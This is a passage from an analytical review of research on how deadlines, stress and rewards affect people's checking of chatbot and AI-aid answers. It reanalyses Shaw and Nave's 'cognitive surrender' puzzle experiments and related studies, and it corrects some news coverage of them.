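With two seconds to look, participants in the face-matching experiment got 62.8% of pairs right on their own and 77.6% with the system's help. The system alone got 92.3% right, so participants would have done better by copying all its answers. Under time pressure they relied on it too little overall, even though they also accepted some of its errors.

Time pressure can widen the gap between a person and an AI by making the person less accurate. In Swaroop and colleagues' larger experiment, people working alone scored 66% without the clocks and 51% with them, while the AI scored 70%. A reasonable person would rely on the AI more with the clocks running. In the checking rule, hurrying lowers d, the chance that a check catches an error, and probably raises the chance that a check leads someone to reject a correct answer.

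This argument depends on the AI being better at the case in hand. Hua and colleagues told participants how accurate their system was on average, but accuracy can vary widely between cases. The pathologists' model was very accurate on about half of the images and much worse on some of the others, so following it equally closely on all of them would have been a mistake. Automated aids also don't always help. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy was 90.4% under low time pressure and 83.7% under high time pressure, and people did slightly worse with an automated aid (86.3%) than without one (88.3%).

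Copying the system also defeats the purpose of having a person check it. A passport officer who always agreed with Hua and colleagues' system would be right more often than the hurried participants, but would catch none of its errors. If letting an impostor through is much worse than delaying an honest traveller, the officer shouldn't be aiming for the highest overall accuracy. Giving the officer more time may help more than asking them to be more vigilant.

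### What carries over to chatbots

These experiments resemble a search page with an AI summary at the top. If the history student sees 1807 there at ten to midnight, rejecting it takes extra work. The student may also remember the date less reliably in a hurry. A deadline would probably make the student more likely to accept the summary, and Swaroop and colleagues' smaller experiment suggests that habits formed in a rush could continue after the rush ends.

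The size of the effect doesn't carry over to longer chatbot answers, because participants made brief judgements, choosing between a few options or giving a percentage, with no long answer to read or source to open. Hua and colleagues removed the faces before showing the advice, so their experiment can't show whether a deadline stops people from verifying an answer. The alien task comes closer, because people could test the AI's recommendation against the rules. But that check took about a minute and needed only what was on the screen, whereas checking a chatbot's summary of a book could take an afternoon. A deadline could make such a long check impossible, which would make its effect larger than in these experiments.

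People using a chatbot also decide whether to ask it anything, so Shaw and Nave's timed experiment with an optional chatbot needs separate treatment. Chatbot users may also ask for a whole essay or program, and then they have no first answer of their own to compare with the AI's.

*Offloading Score* (2026) used a more realistic task. Forty people built web applications with any AI tools they liked, 20 of them in one hour and 20 in four. The study used the two time limits to validate a new measure of reliance. It cited the work of Swaroop, Rosbach and Hua, among others, as "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance. On that basis, a valid measure should give the one-hour group higher scores. Because the design assumes the effect, higher scores in that group would not be independent evidence for it. "Robust" is also too strong, because Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier studies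 in which time pressure reduced reliance on automated advice as well as studies in which it increased reliance.

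## Deadlines when people choose whether to ask a chatbot

When people can choose whether to ask a chatbot, a deadline can change how often they ask as well as what they do with the answer. Hurried people might ask more because they want a quick answer, or less because asking takes time. Shaw and Nave ran the main experiment on this and analysed it in two ways. In one analysis, hurried people followed wrong answers about as often as unhurried people did, but in the other they deferred to the chatbot more.

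### An easy answer to check

All three of Shaw and Nave's experiments used the same seven puzzles and the same optional chatbot, which was right or wrong at random. In the bat-and-ball question, the tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents. But the bat would then cost $1.10, and the two together would cost $1.20. To solve the puzzle, call the price of the ball x. The bat costs x + 1, so:

x + (x + 1) = 1.10

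2x = 0.10

x = 0.05

Finding the right answer takes some algebra or a few guesses, but testing 10 cents only takes adding two prices, so t in the checking rule is a few seconds. People who accept 10 cents from the chatbot have therefore either skipped this quick check or done it badly.

Study 1 had no deadline. It took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, 121 of whom had no chatbot. When the others consulted a chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it about four times out of five.

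Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, although about half of its answers were wrong. They rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for people working alone. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who happened to receive more wrong answers from the chatbot.

In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments in which 3,132 people were given difficult questions and wrong AI advice, and could decline to answer. With AI available, people almost stopped saying "I don't know". They were right about a third as often as people without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. The drop in "I don't know" answers occurred whether people had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested. Choosing to ask may therefore matter less once people have seen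 the answer.

### What counts as cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave describe AI as a "System 3" that works alongside a person's intuition (System 1) and deliberation (System 2). They distinguish cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts the AI's answer as their own with little scrutiny, from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking, as an accountant does with a calculator. They expected surrender to be more likely under time pressure because hurried people deliberate less.

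Shaw and Nave measured surrender in trials where someone opened the chatbot and it was wrong. Across the three experiments, people gave the chatbot's wrong answer in 73.2% of these trials, which counted as surrender. In 19.7% they rejected it and gave the right answer, which counted as offloading. In the other 7.1% they rejected it but gave a different wrong answer, which counted as a failed override.

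People's answers can't show as much about their thinking as these labels imply. Someone who copies 10 cents at a glance counts as surrendering, but so does someone who thinks about it for a minute and misses the flaw. People who reject the chatbot's answer and find the right one have done the hardest part of the work, so "offloading" is an odd name for this and "right override" is plainer.

Surrender isn't always a mistake either. Shaw told Dolan that it can make reasoning faster and more accurate, but it makes people's decisions depend on the AI. Someone who surrendered to a chatbot that was right 95% of the time would do very well on these puzzles.

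### Thirty seconds a puzzle

Study 2 had 485 participants, 138 from a university laboratory's pool and 347 from Prolific. Shaw and Nave randomly assigned 228 of them to a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle and the other 257 to no time limit. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one randomly placed puzzle.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no chatbot available | 46.9% | 32.6% |
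| Correct, chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Opened the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed a right answer after opening it | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed a wrong answer after opening it | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The deadline cut accuracy by 13 or 14 percentage points, with or without the chatbot. It did not lead people to open the chatbot more often, and those who opened it did not follow more of its wrong answers. Across all trials where the chatbot's answer was wrong, including those where people didn't open it, they adopted that answer about 40% of the time without the deadline and 36% with it. These are rough estimates, made by multiplying the rate of opening the chatbot by the rate of following its wrong answers.

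These results don't fit the prediction that a deadline would make people rely on the chatbot more. Shaw and Nave also found no sign that the deadline reduced accuracy by a different amount when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.937).

The deadline lowered the share of right answers that people followed by 13 points. Hurried people even followed right answers less often than wrong ones. A deadline doesn't seem to give anyone a good reason to reject a right answer, so many of these people may have run out of time before they could enter it. If so, timeouts should also have reduced how often people followed wrong answers. A fall in the same proportion would have taken that rate from 74.6% to about 63%, but it only fell to 72.3%. Perhaps the hurried people who did answer in time were worse at telling right from wrong, but the test for such a difference was not significant (p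 = 0.102).

### Why the pooled analysis finds more surrender

Shaw and Nave also combined the trials from all three experiments and reported that time pressure increased surrender, with an odds ratio of 3.19. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no effect, so 3.19 sounds like a large effect.

The effect looks much smaller in percentages. When people consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer, time pressure lowered the rate of correct overrides by about 12 points, to 6.2%. It raised the rate of failed overrides, in which people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the question wrong, by about 8 points, to 13.8%. People accepted the wrong answer (surrender) in the remaining 80% of these trials, compared with about 76% without time pressure.

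A 4-point rise can produce such a high odds ratio if the calculation leaves out failed overrides. Hurried people surrendered about 13 times for every correct override (80 ÷ 6.2), while unhurried people surrendered about 4 times (76 ÷ 18). Dividing 13 by 4 gives an odds ratio of roughly 3. For the experiment in which Shaw and Nave offered rewards and feedback, the same method gives 0.37, close to the 0.38 they report, so they very likely made this comparison.

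The size and even the direction of the effect depend on the comparison:

| Comparison when the chatbot was wrong | No pressure | Time pressure | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: followed it or did not | 74.6 to 25.4 | 72.3 to 27.7 | 0.9 |
| Pooled: surrender or any override | 76 to 24 | 80 to 20 | 1.3 |
| Pooled: surrender or right override | 76 to 18 | 80 to 6.2 | 3.1 |

These ratios are calculated directly from the percentages, whereas Shaw and Nave's 3.19 is an estimate from a statistical model. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate runs from 1.03 to 9.88, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a very large one.

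The analyses also seem to count different trials. Only Study 2 had a time limit, so the 72.3% who followed wrong answers and the 80% who surrendered must come from the same group of hurried people. Timeouts could explain the gap. For example, if people consulted a wrong chatbot in 1,000 hurried trials, gave its answer in 723 and ran out of time in 96, the rate would be 72.3% with the timeouts included and 80% (723 ÷ 904) without them. Both ways of counting are defensible, because someone who runs out of time has neither followed the chatbot nor clearly rejected its answer.

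The two analyses also compare hurried people with different groups. In Study 2, Shaw and Nave compared them with people randomly assigned to have no time limit. The pooled analysis appears to use unhurried people from all three experiments, because it measures the effects of time pressure and rewards from the same baseline, a right-override rate of about 18%. The comparison within Study 2 is safer because participants in different experiments may differ in other ways too.

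Neither analysis can show whether people surrendered to the chatbot or to their own first thought, because the chatbot's answer often matched that thought. Hurried people probably fall back on first thoughts more often, so even a real increase in surrender might have little to do with AI.

The largest change was in how often people were right after rejecting the chatbot's wrong answer. In the pooled figures, people rejected wrong answers almost as often under time pressure (20% of trials) as without it (24%), but about three-quarters of these overrides were right without time pressure and fewer than a third with it. In the checking rule, this looks like a fall in d, the chance that a check catches the error. Hurried people could still suspect the chatbot but had less time to find a better answer. The fall may be smaller than it looks if some of the failed overrides were timeouts.

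### How news reports described the results

Ars Technica's *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (2026) correctly reports that the timer reduced people's tendency to correct the faulty AI by 12 percentage points. Failed overrides rose by about 8 points, and surrender, in which people accepted the wrong answer, rose by only about 4. The odds ratio and some press coverage, including this article, can give the impression that deadlines simply increase surrender. Dolan is more careful, writing that reliance on the chatbot "remained strong" under the time limit.

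Reports of Study 1 have also confused using the chatbot with having access to it. Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, writes that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time, but this is true only of the trials in which they opened the chatbot. The figure is 42% across all trials in which the chatbot's answer was wrong, including those in which people didn't open it.

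Wharton Executive Education (2026) confuses having a chatbot available with consulting it. Its summary reports that accuracy rose by 25 points when participants "consulted the AI" and it was right, and fell by 15 points when it was wrong. Those averages include the many trials in which people had a chatbot but never opened it. Among people who did open it, 92.7% adopted the right answer when it gave one, and at most 20.2% got the puzzle right when it gave a wrong one. People working alone got 45.8% right, so the gain was 47 points and the loss at least 26. People who found a puzzle hard may have been more likely to open the chatbot, so these gaps don't reliably measure its effect.

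### Asking takes time too

Chatbot use didn't rise in Study 2, perhaps partly because 30 seconds is very little time to use a chatbot. The bat-and-ball question is about 23 words long, so typing it at 40 words a minute would take about 35 seconds. Someone who pasted it in or shortened it would still have to wait for the reply, read it and enter an answer, so guessing may be quicker for an easy puzzle.

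Accuracy fell less under the deadline among people who used the chatbot regularly. Shaw and Nave compared 315 people who opened the chatbot for at least two puzzles with 170 who opened it once or never. Among those who rarely or never used it, accuracy fell from 51.5% without the deadline to 34.0% with the deadline. Among regular users, it fell from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong.

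If the chatbot was right half the time, regular users averaged about 50% without the time limit and 42% with it. They scored about the same as people who rarely or never asked when there was no limit, and 8 points higher under the limit. With a chatbot that was wrong only one time in 20, the same behaviour would have given regular users about 68% under the limit, twice the score of people who rarely or never asked. But participants chose whether to use the chatbot, and those who did trusted AI more and enjoyed effortful thinking less. The time limit may also have changed who ended up in each group.

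On longer tasks, asking a chatbot can save much more time. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay. Participants played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused if lawsuits against it were dropped. They had seven documents of varying relevance and reliability. A chatbot based on GPT-4o could answer questions about all of them, but different groups could use it at different times. The researchers gave points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about their reliability, and deducted points for errors.

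| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who got it only at the end. With 30 minutes, they wrote worse ones. The effect of the chatbot's timing therefore depended on how long people had (p < 0.001). But with either time limit, people who had it from the start did not score significantly differently from people who never had it. This makes the evidence that a chatbot helps hurried writers and harms unhurried ones weaker than it looks from the averages.

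Zhi and colleagues didn't plant errors, and they found no case in testing where the chatbot misrepresented a document, so we can't tell from the essays whether hurried people accept more wrong answers. The researchers also asked participants afterwards which documents were trustworthy, which gives a rough idea of how closely they had looked at the sources. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout judged 34.0% of the documents correctly, compared with 44.3% for people without it. With 10 minutes, the scores were 28.3% and 35.3%, and the difference was not significant. People with less time judged the sources less accurately, but the gap between those with and without a chatbot didn't widen.

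### Hackathon teams and physics students

Most real deadlines are hours or weeks away, so people have time to ask a chatbot for something much larger than the answer to a puzzle. At a hackathon, teams build software from scratch in a day or two. In *Quick Build, Careful Check?*, Zhou, Serebrenik and Nolte (2026) interviewed four people from different teams at a 28-hour hackathon in central Europe in September 2025. One said their team could not have finished in two days without AI.

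All four wanted to check or adjust what the AI produced, although none of their teams had rules requiring it. One said that the code had to be checked line by line, and that the team had also compared one model's answers with another's. A computer science student said they normally gave the AI small tasks so they could review each result, but at the hackathon had to "let it write a bigger chunk of code". The student later worried about being unable to explain every part of it.

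Asking for larger pieces makes checking harder even for someone who still intends to check. A longer block of code takes more time to review, which raises t, and its mistakes are easier to miss, which lowers d. Researchers can't observe this in a puzzle experiment because they decide how large each question is.

Zhou and colleagues write in their discussion that "participants" abandoned small chunks under pressure, but only this student describes doing so. Another of the four, a software engineer working in data science for the first time, often lacked the mathematical knowledge to judge the AI's output, so more time might not have helped much. The event also encouraged heavy use of AI by making skilful use one of the judging criteria.

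Students with a longer deadline described similar shortcuts. Fredly, Odden and Zwickl (2026) interviewed 19 students at the University of Oslo in autumn 2024 for *How undergraduate physics students use generative AI for computational modeling*. The students had written a compulsory but ungraded "computational essay", which combines text with working code, for an electromagnetism course. The instructions encouraged them to use AI critically, and most used a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-4o.

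About half said time pressure had influenced how they used AI. One, whom the researchers call George, used it to write code for the first time because the project was large and time was short. He had it translate a program from C++ to Python and looked over the result. Some of the mathematics was beyond him, so he "just had to trust" that the AI had got it right. Another student, also short of time, put together a whole essay from AI-written code and the AI's explanations of that code. The essay contained several errors, but the teaching assistant accepted it after the student admitted how he had made it.

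Unlike the time limit on the 30-second puzzles, the deadline led some of these students to use AI more. Asking AI saved them hours of programming, while in Study 2 it used up much of the time available. Using AI more doesn't necessarily mean checking it less. All the students who generated code inspected it in some way, but many only made sure that it "looked right". They described this as their usual approach, whether or not they were rushed.

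Interviews can uncover reasons and habits that an experimenter might not think to test, such as asking for bigger chunks. They can't show how much a deadline changes how often people check AI answers, because nobody observed the same people doing the same work without one. The hackathon student relied on memory to compare the event with ordinary work. People may also remember checking more than they did, or be embarrassed to admit how little they checked. Fredly and colleagues point out that students who relied on AI most heavily may have been less willing to take part. Seven of their 13 groups supplied chat logs, which helped the researchers compare what students said with what they had asked the AI.

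The students were also partly responsible for their own time pressure. They had about three weeks for an essay that most finished in a couple of days, and many were short of time because they had put it off or had other work. Students who put off an essay may be anxious about it or uninterested in it, and either could affect how they check the chatbot's answers, even with a week to spare.

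## Stress and anxiety as distinct from lack of time

A student with a week left to finish an essay has time to check a chatbot's answers but may still be anxious about the grade, or about something unrelated. If anxiety by itself makes people check less often or less well, giving them more time won't solve the problem. Few studies separate the effects of anxiety from those of limited time, partly because deadlines are stressful.

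### How stress could change checking

Doroc, Yadav and Murawski (2025), in *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*, describe two bodily responses to stress. Heart rate and sweating increase within seconds and return to normal within minutes after the stressful event ends. The hormone cortisol rises more slowly and stays high for another 40 to 60 minutes, so someone who feels calm when they start work after an argument can still be affected by it.

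Stress may narrow attention. If so, anxious people would check AI answers as often as calm people but catch fewer errors. Omissions would be especially easy to miss, because nothing on the screen shows what a summary has left out.

Stress also seems to impair working memory, which holds information while a person uses it. Comparing a chatbot's summary with a chapter takes much more working memory than looking up a date. If stress affects checking by impairing working memory, it should make people worse at complicated checks and have little effect on simple ones. Complicated checks might also take longer, which would lead people to skip more of them.

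Anxious people may also rely on AI for reassurance, because a confident answer relieves worry and checking it risks bringing the worry back. If so, they would ask the chatbot more often, follow more of its answers whether right or wrong, and open fewer outside sources. Research on human advice offers some support. In the eight experiments reported in *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (2012), anxious people sought and relied on advice more than people in a neutral mood. Journals have retracted other papers by the paper's first author, Francesca Gino, so the finding shouldn't carry much weight alone. It also may not extend to AI. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review, notes that people anxious about technology itself tend to mistrust it, which could make them less likely to ask a chatbot.

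Stress can also make people more vigilant. A vigilant student would check more and reject more of the chatbot's answers, including correct ones. This could cancel out the effect of seeking reassurance, so a study that measured only how often people followed the AI might find no change even if stress had altered how they checked.

Stress does not always make thinking worse. Shields and colleagues (2016) found that people who had just done a stressful task scored higher than a comparison group on a test of decision-making competence. But in an experiment that McGuire and Bernkopf cite, people who took hydrocortisone, a form of cortisol, did worse on the Cognitive Reflection Test, the source of Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

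### Stress can make people feel rushed

Doroc and colleagues tested 42 people, mostly university students, on two days. On one day, participants took the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard way to induce stress. They spent five minutes preparing a speech to persuade a panel to hire them for their dream job. Then, in front of two supposed experts, they gave the speech and counted down from 2047 in steps of 17. On the other day, they talked about their hobbies and counted up in steps of 15 with nobody judging them.

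After each session, participants answered 72 questions, each about eight items with weights and dollar values. They had up to 40 seconds to decide whether any combination of items stayed within a weight limit and reached a target value. Higher cortisol led to worse decisions. It also led people to experience time pressure more often, although the time limit was the same on both days. A student who feels rushed may therefore be reacting to stress rather than to a lack of time.

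In an unplanned analysis, the researchers found that decisions were worst when stress and time pressure occurred together. Their popular account, Open Forum's *How does stress affect decision making?*, goes further and says that stress had little or no effect without time pressure. The journal article concludes more cautiously that stress impairs decisions and that time pressure may change by how much. If the popular account is right, stress should impair an anxious student's decisions less when the student has plenty of time. Participants in the experiment had no advice from an AI or anyone else.

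### Doctors searching against the clock

*How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues, 2020) illustrates how hard it is to separate stress from hurry. In the study, 85 final-year medical students, 16 physicians and 8 nurses answered 16 medical questions. One question asked whether a patient could start nicotine replacement therapy two days after a heart attack (the answer is yes). Participants answered first from their own knowledge and then with a search engine similar to PubMed, which covered about 733,000 medical articles. They had no chatbot, so they had to find and read the evidence themselves.

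The researchers randomly set the search limit at three, six or nine minutes and kept a countdown on the screen. After each question, participants rated whether they had had enough time. The researchers used these ratings to sort the answers into three levels of time pressure.

| Time pressure, as rated by participants | Correct before searching | Correct after searching |
|---|---|---|
| High | 30.7% | 41.0% |
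| Medium | 35.4% | 54.9% |
| Low | 36.1% | 64.7% |

Searching raised accuracy by about 29 percentage points under low pressure but only 10 under high pressure. Under high pressure, participants corrected fewer of their wrong answers and more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Hurried checks therefore seem more likely to introduce errors.

Average stress ratings were 42% lower and confidence was 46% higher under low time pressure than under high time pressure. The study can't show that stress made the searches fail, because it asked participants how much stress they felt "due to time pressure", which tied stress to hurry. The comparison also relied on ratings of time pressure, which could depend on the question. If the evidence for a question was hard to find, a participant might run short of time, feel stressed and get the answer wrong. Comparing the randomly assigned time limits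 would have avoided this problem.

Van der Vegt and colleagues also didn't report how many searches people made or how many articles they opened, so the study can't rule out that hurried participants searched less or read less carefully. The researchers excluded 85 of the 1,744 answers because the participant hadn't searched at all. That made sense for evaluating a search engine, but a study of verification needs to count how often people skip the search.

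Some research uses "stress" to mean a time limit. In *The Effects of Task Difficulty and Stress on Trust*, for example, participants worked through mazes with an unreliable navigation aid, and the stressor was time pressure.

### Surveys of stressed students

In *Differentiation under pressure*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,157 graduate students in China about their time pressure and, separately, their anxiety about unfinished research. Students rated both on five-point scales, along with how much they expected generative AI to improve their work and how much they depended on it.

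Students who scored one point higher on time pressure scored 0.39 points higher on dependence. The researchers split this association into parts. One point more time pressure went with 0.733 points more anxiety, and one point more anxiety went with 0.221 points more dependence, so the path through anxiety was:

0.733 × 0.221 = 0.162

The indirect association, through expecting AI to help, was 0.108, and the remaining 0.124 was direct. Anxiety accounted for about 41% of the total.

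This calculation makes anxiety and time pressure look easier to separate than they were. Their scores had a correlation of 0.717, but random error in short questionnaires weakens correlations. The standard correction, which uses the reliability figures for the two scales, raises the correlation to about 0.91, so the students who felt short of time were very nearly the same students who felt anxious.

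The team also sorted students into four profiles:

| Profile | Share of students | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 46.4% | Moderate on all four measures |
| High dependence | 39.9% | High time pressure, anxiety and expectations, and the most dependence |
| High expectation, low anxiety | 7.9% | Highest expectations, lowest anxiety, moderately high dependence |
| All low | 5.8% | Low on all four measures |

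The high-dependence students rated their own critical thinking higher than the balanced students did. They may use AI heavily and still question its answers. Or some students may tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of content, which would raise their scores for pressure, dependence and critical thinking alike.

Liu and Hou (2026), in *Problematic reliance on generative AI among university students*, surveyed 242 students online between January and April 2026. They measured problematic reliance with four items on using AI too much, finding it hard to cut down, struggling to complete work independently, and feeling uneasy or frustrated without AI. Students one standard deviation higher on academic stress scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on problematic reliance, with the other factors in the model held constant (path coefficient 0.230).

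Liu and Hou also asked whether students used AI to calm themselves or cope with frustration. If reassurance drove reliance, such use should have strongly predicted it, but the path coefficient was only 0.061 and not significant. The sample could reliably detect only coefficients of about 0.16 or more, so a small effect remains possible, but the result is evidence against reassurance as a major cause.

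Neither survey can show that stress reduces checking. Both measured dependence rather than checking, and a student who checks every answer could still feel uneasy without a chatbot. Both also relied on students' self-reports from a single point in time, so they can't show whether stress or dependence came first. Relying on AI might leave students less able to work alone and therefore more stressed. Some other cause, such as a badly taught course, could increase both.

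A small pilot study suggests that dependence on AI could make working without it more stressful. *Conceptualizing “Noaiphobia”* (2026) reports that 18 students who used AI for writing every day found a writing task far more stressful without it than with it (73 against 28 on a visual scale), and their heart rates were also higher without it. But almost anyone might find writing easier with help, so without a comparison group of people who rarely use AI, the study can't show that daily use caused the added stress.

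### Experiments that induce stress

Researchers can separate stress from lack of time by making some people anxious before a task and then giving everyone the same amount of time. McGuire and Bernkopf (2023) did this in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* with 80 people at the US Naval Postgraduate School, nearly all of them on active duty. Half took the Trier Social Stress Test and half took a harmless version. Cortisol and anxiety scores rose only in the stressed group.

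Participants then predicted the next number in a sequence of 1s, 2s and 3s. They made a choice, saw an AI partner's choice and gave a final answer. One partner was right 90% of the time and the other 60%, although the researchers had initially told participants that both were about 90% accurate. The study measured reliance as the share of disagreements in which a participant switched to the AI's choice.

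McGuire and Bernkopf found that stress had no significant overall effect on reliance, although they had predicted an increase. Stress did increase how much people said they trusted both partners (p = 0.009).

Some of the 63 men didn't know they were earning money for correct answers. In that group, stressed men relied on the 90%-accurate partner less than unstressed men did (p = 0.034). These stressed men relied on it only 10 percentage points more than on the less accurate partner, compared with 27 points for stressed men who knew about the money. Stress may have made the men who didn't know about the money worse at learning which partner was more accurate, which would mostly cause them to reject good advice (underreliance). However, each group had only about 16 men, so this could easily be a chance result.

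In *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction*, Yang, Zhu and Rau (2026) predicted instead that stress would make people trust AI less and follow less of its advice. They had 36 people spend three minutes imagining themselves in a mild, moderate or severe COVID-19 emergency. Participants then made choices about life in quarantine, saw an AI advisor's recommendations and could change their choices.

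Trust was significantly lower in the high-stress group, averaging 3.69 out of 7 compared with 4.66 in the low-stress group, but the groups didn't differ significantly in how often they accepted the advice. When buying supplies for a group, the stressed participants accepted 55% of conflicting recommendations and the low-stress participants 30%, though each condition had only 12 people. One stressed participant said they felt unsure when choosing for others and "almost always followed its advice". This fits the reassurance explanation better than the trust scores do. However, the choices had no right answers, so the experiment couldn't measure overreliance.

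Stress therefore raised trust in one experiment and lowered it in the other, without clearly changing reliance in either. The samples were too small to rule out a moderate effect. More importantly, neither task let people verify the AI's advice, because the number sequence had no source to look up and the quarantine choices had no correct answer.

A planned undergraduate project led by Jazmin Elek would come closer to measuring overreliance. It would give 24 people driving directions, some of them wrong, under high or low stress. The researchers plan to create the stress through conversation during the drive. This would also distract the drivers, so if they followed wrong directions more often, the cause could be divided attention instead of stress.

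### The missing experiment

A search found no experiments that induced stress and then logged whether people verified a chatbot's answers. Such an experiment could combine the Trier test with Yazan and colleagues' method of recording visits to other websites. Before the task, half of the participants would go through the stressful version of the test and half the harmless version. Within each half, some would have a tight time limit and others no limit. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* found that people rely more on algorithms when a task is harder, so everyone would get the same questions.

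The chatbot should be optional and usually right, with a few planted errors. Some errors should be easy to check, such as a wrong date, and others should require comparing a summary with a long source. Researchers would record how often people asked the chatbot, how often they checked its answers, and how often those checks caught an error. They would also need ratings of how anxious and how rushed people felt, since stress can make people feel rushed even without a time limit. The task would have to finish within about 40 minutes of the stressful part so that cortisol was high throughout.

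The experiment would need far more people than the existing ones. Suppose stress reduces the verification rate from 60% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group, with one answer from each person, is about:

7.85 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² = 385

That makes 770 people, almost ten times as many as McGuire and Bernkopf had. Asking each person more questions would help only a little if most people check either every time or never, as in Yazan and colleagues' experiment.

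Putting 385 people through a live speech in front of judges would be slow and expensive. *Stress Effects on Mood, HPA Axis, and Autonomic Response* (Giles, Mahoney and colleagues, 2014) compares the Trier test with two alternatives that need fewer staff: holding a hand in cold water while someone watches, and doing mental arithmetic on a computer. *Inducing and Recording Acute Stress Responses on a Large Scale* (Norden, Hofmann and colleagues, 2022) presents a Digital Stress Test that people can take remotely, which would make testing 385 people more practical.

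If stressed people checked answers as often as others but caught fewer errors, the likely cause would be narrowed attention or strained working memory. Comparing easy checks with hard ones would help show which was responsible. If stressed people asked the chatbot more and opened fewer outside sources, they were probably looking for reassurance. If stress mattered only for people with a tight time limit, extending deadlines might protect anxious students as well as busy ones.

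## Motivation: rewards, goals and willingness to think

A calm student with a week to spare may still paste a wrong date from an AI answer into an essay on the history of abolition because checking it doesn't seem worth the effort. This low motivation can have quite different causes. The essay may not count towards the student's degree, the student may find the topic dull, or the student may dislike hard thinking whatever the subject.

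In the checking rule, low stakes reduce L, so a student who skips the check on an ungraded essay may be acting reasonably. Boredom doesn't change the consequences of a mistake, but it makes a two-minute check in an encyclopedia feel like ten minutes. A lasting dislike of effortful thought has the same effect on every task. Making the essay count towards the degree would raise the stakes but wouldn't make the subject less boring.

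### Paying people for right answers

Researchers usually study motivation by varying rewards, since paying people for right answers is easy. For their third experiment, Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people through Prolific to solve the same seven puzzles with the same optional chatbot. They randomly assigned 238 of them to earn $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The other 212 got no bonus and no feedback.

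| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no chatbot available | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct, chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct, chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Followed a right answer after opening the chatbot | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Overrode a wrong answer after opening the chatbot | 20.0% | 42.3% |

Reward and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people overrode the chatbot's wrong answers. People also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they hadn't just become more suspicious of it in general. Without reward or feedback, they overrode wrong answers only about 7.5 percentage points more often than right ones, which was not a significant difference. With reward and feedback, the gap was 34.5 points. Even then, people who opened the chatbot followed 57.7% of its wrong answers.

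People given reward and feedback usually found the right answer when they rejected a wrong one from the chatbot. In the pooled analysis of all three experiments, they rejected the chatbot's answer and solved the puzzle in 37.1% of the trials where they consulted it and it was wrong. In about 5%, they rejected its answer but still got the puzzle wrong. Nearly nine in ten of their rejections therefore led to the right answer, compared with fewer than a third under the 30-second limit.

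Participants rated their confidence after every puzzle, before any feedback. Their confidence averaged 82.2% when they had the chatbot and 77.5% when they didn't. It was no lower on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, and reward and feedback didn't reliably change it.

The largest gain in accuracy, almost 22 points, came on the puzzle without a chatbot. Reward and feedback evidently made people better at the puzzles in general, and some of the extra overrides probably came from people who had worked out the answer themselves. That is still a form of verification, but it only works when people can solve the problem, and the history student can't work out the date of an act of Parliament by thinking harder.

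With reward and feedback, accuracy rose most among people who opened the chatbot once or never, from 44.7% to 64.6%. If the chatbot was right half the time, regular users rose from an average of 52% to about 63%, so they no longer did better than people who worked mostly alone. With a chatbot that was wrong only one time in 20, the same behaviour would have given regular users about 83%. A good chatbot would therefore still help people who try harder at these puzzles, although they don't need a poor one.

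### What the feedback taught people

Shaw and Nave gave the reward and the feedback to the same group, so their experiment can't show how much either did alone. Participants could earn at most $1.40 from the seven bonuses, plus a chance in the lottery. Such a small sum may have been enough to make them try harder, but the feedback also gave them useful information.

Someone who copied the chatbot's answer and then learned it was wrong found out that the chatbot makes mistakes. In the checking rule, the reward raises L, while the feedback raises the person's estimate of p. People also learn from feedback that the obvious answer to these puzzles is often wrong, which would help them even on the puzzle without a chatbot.

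The feedback was unusually informative because the chatbot was wrong so often. Someone who asked it about all six puzzles where it was available had a 98% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. If the chatbot had been wrong 5% of the time, that chance would have been about 26%. Most people would then have learned from the feedback only that the chatbot's answers were right, which could have led them to check less.

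Separating the effect of the reward from that of the feedback would take four groups: one with the reward, one with the feedback, one with both and one with neither. If the reward accounted for most of the effect, a teacher could get students to check a chatbot's answers more by making an essay count for more. If the feedback did, students would need to find out when a chatbot had misled them, and outside an experiment they often don't.

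### Other experiments with money

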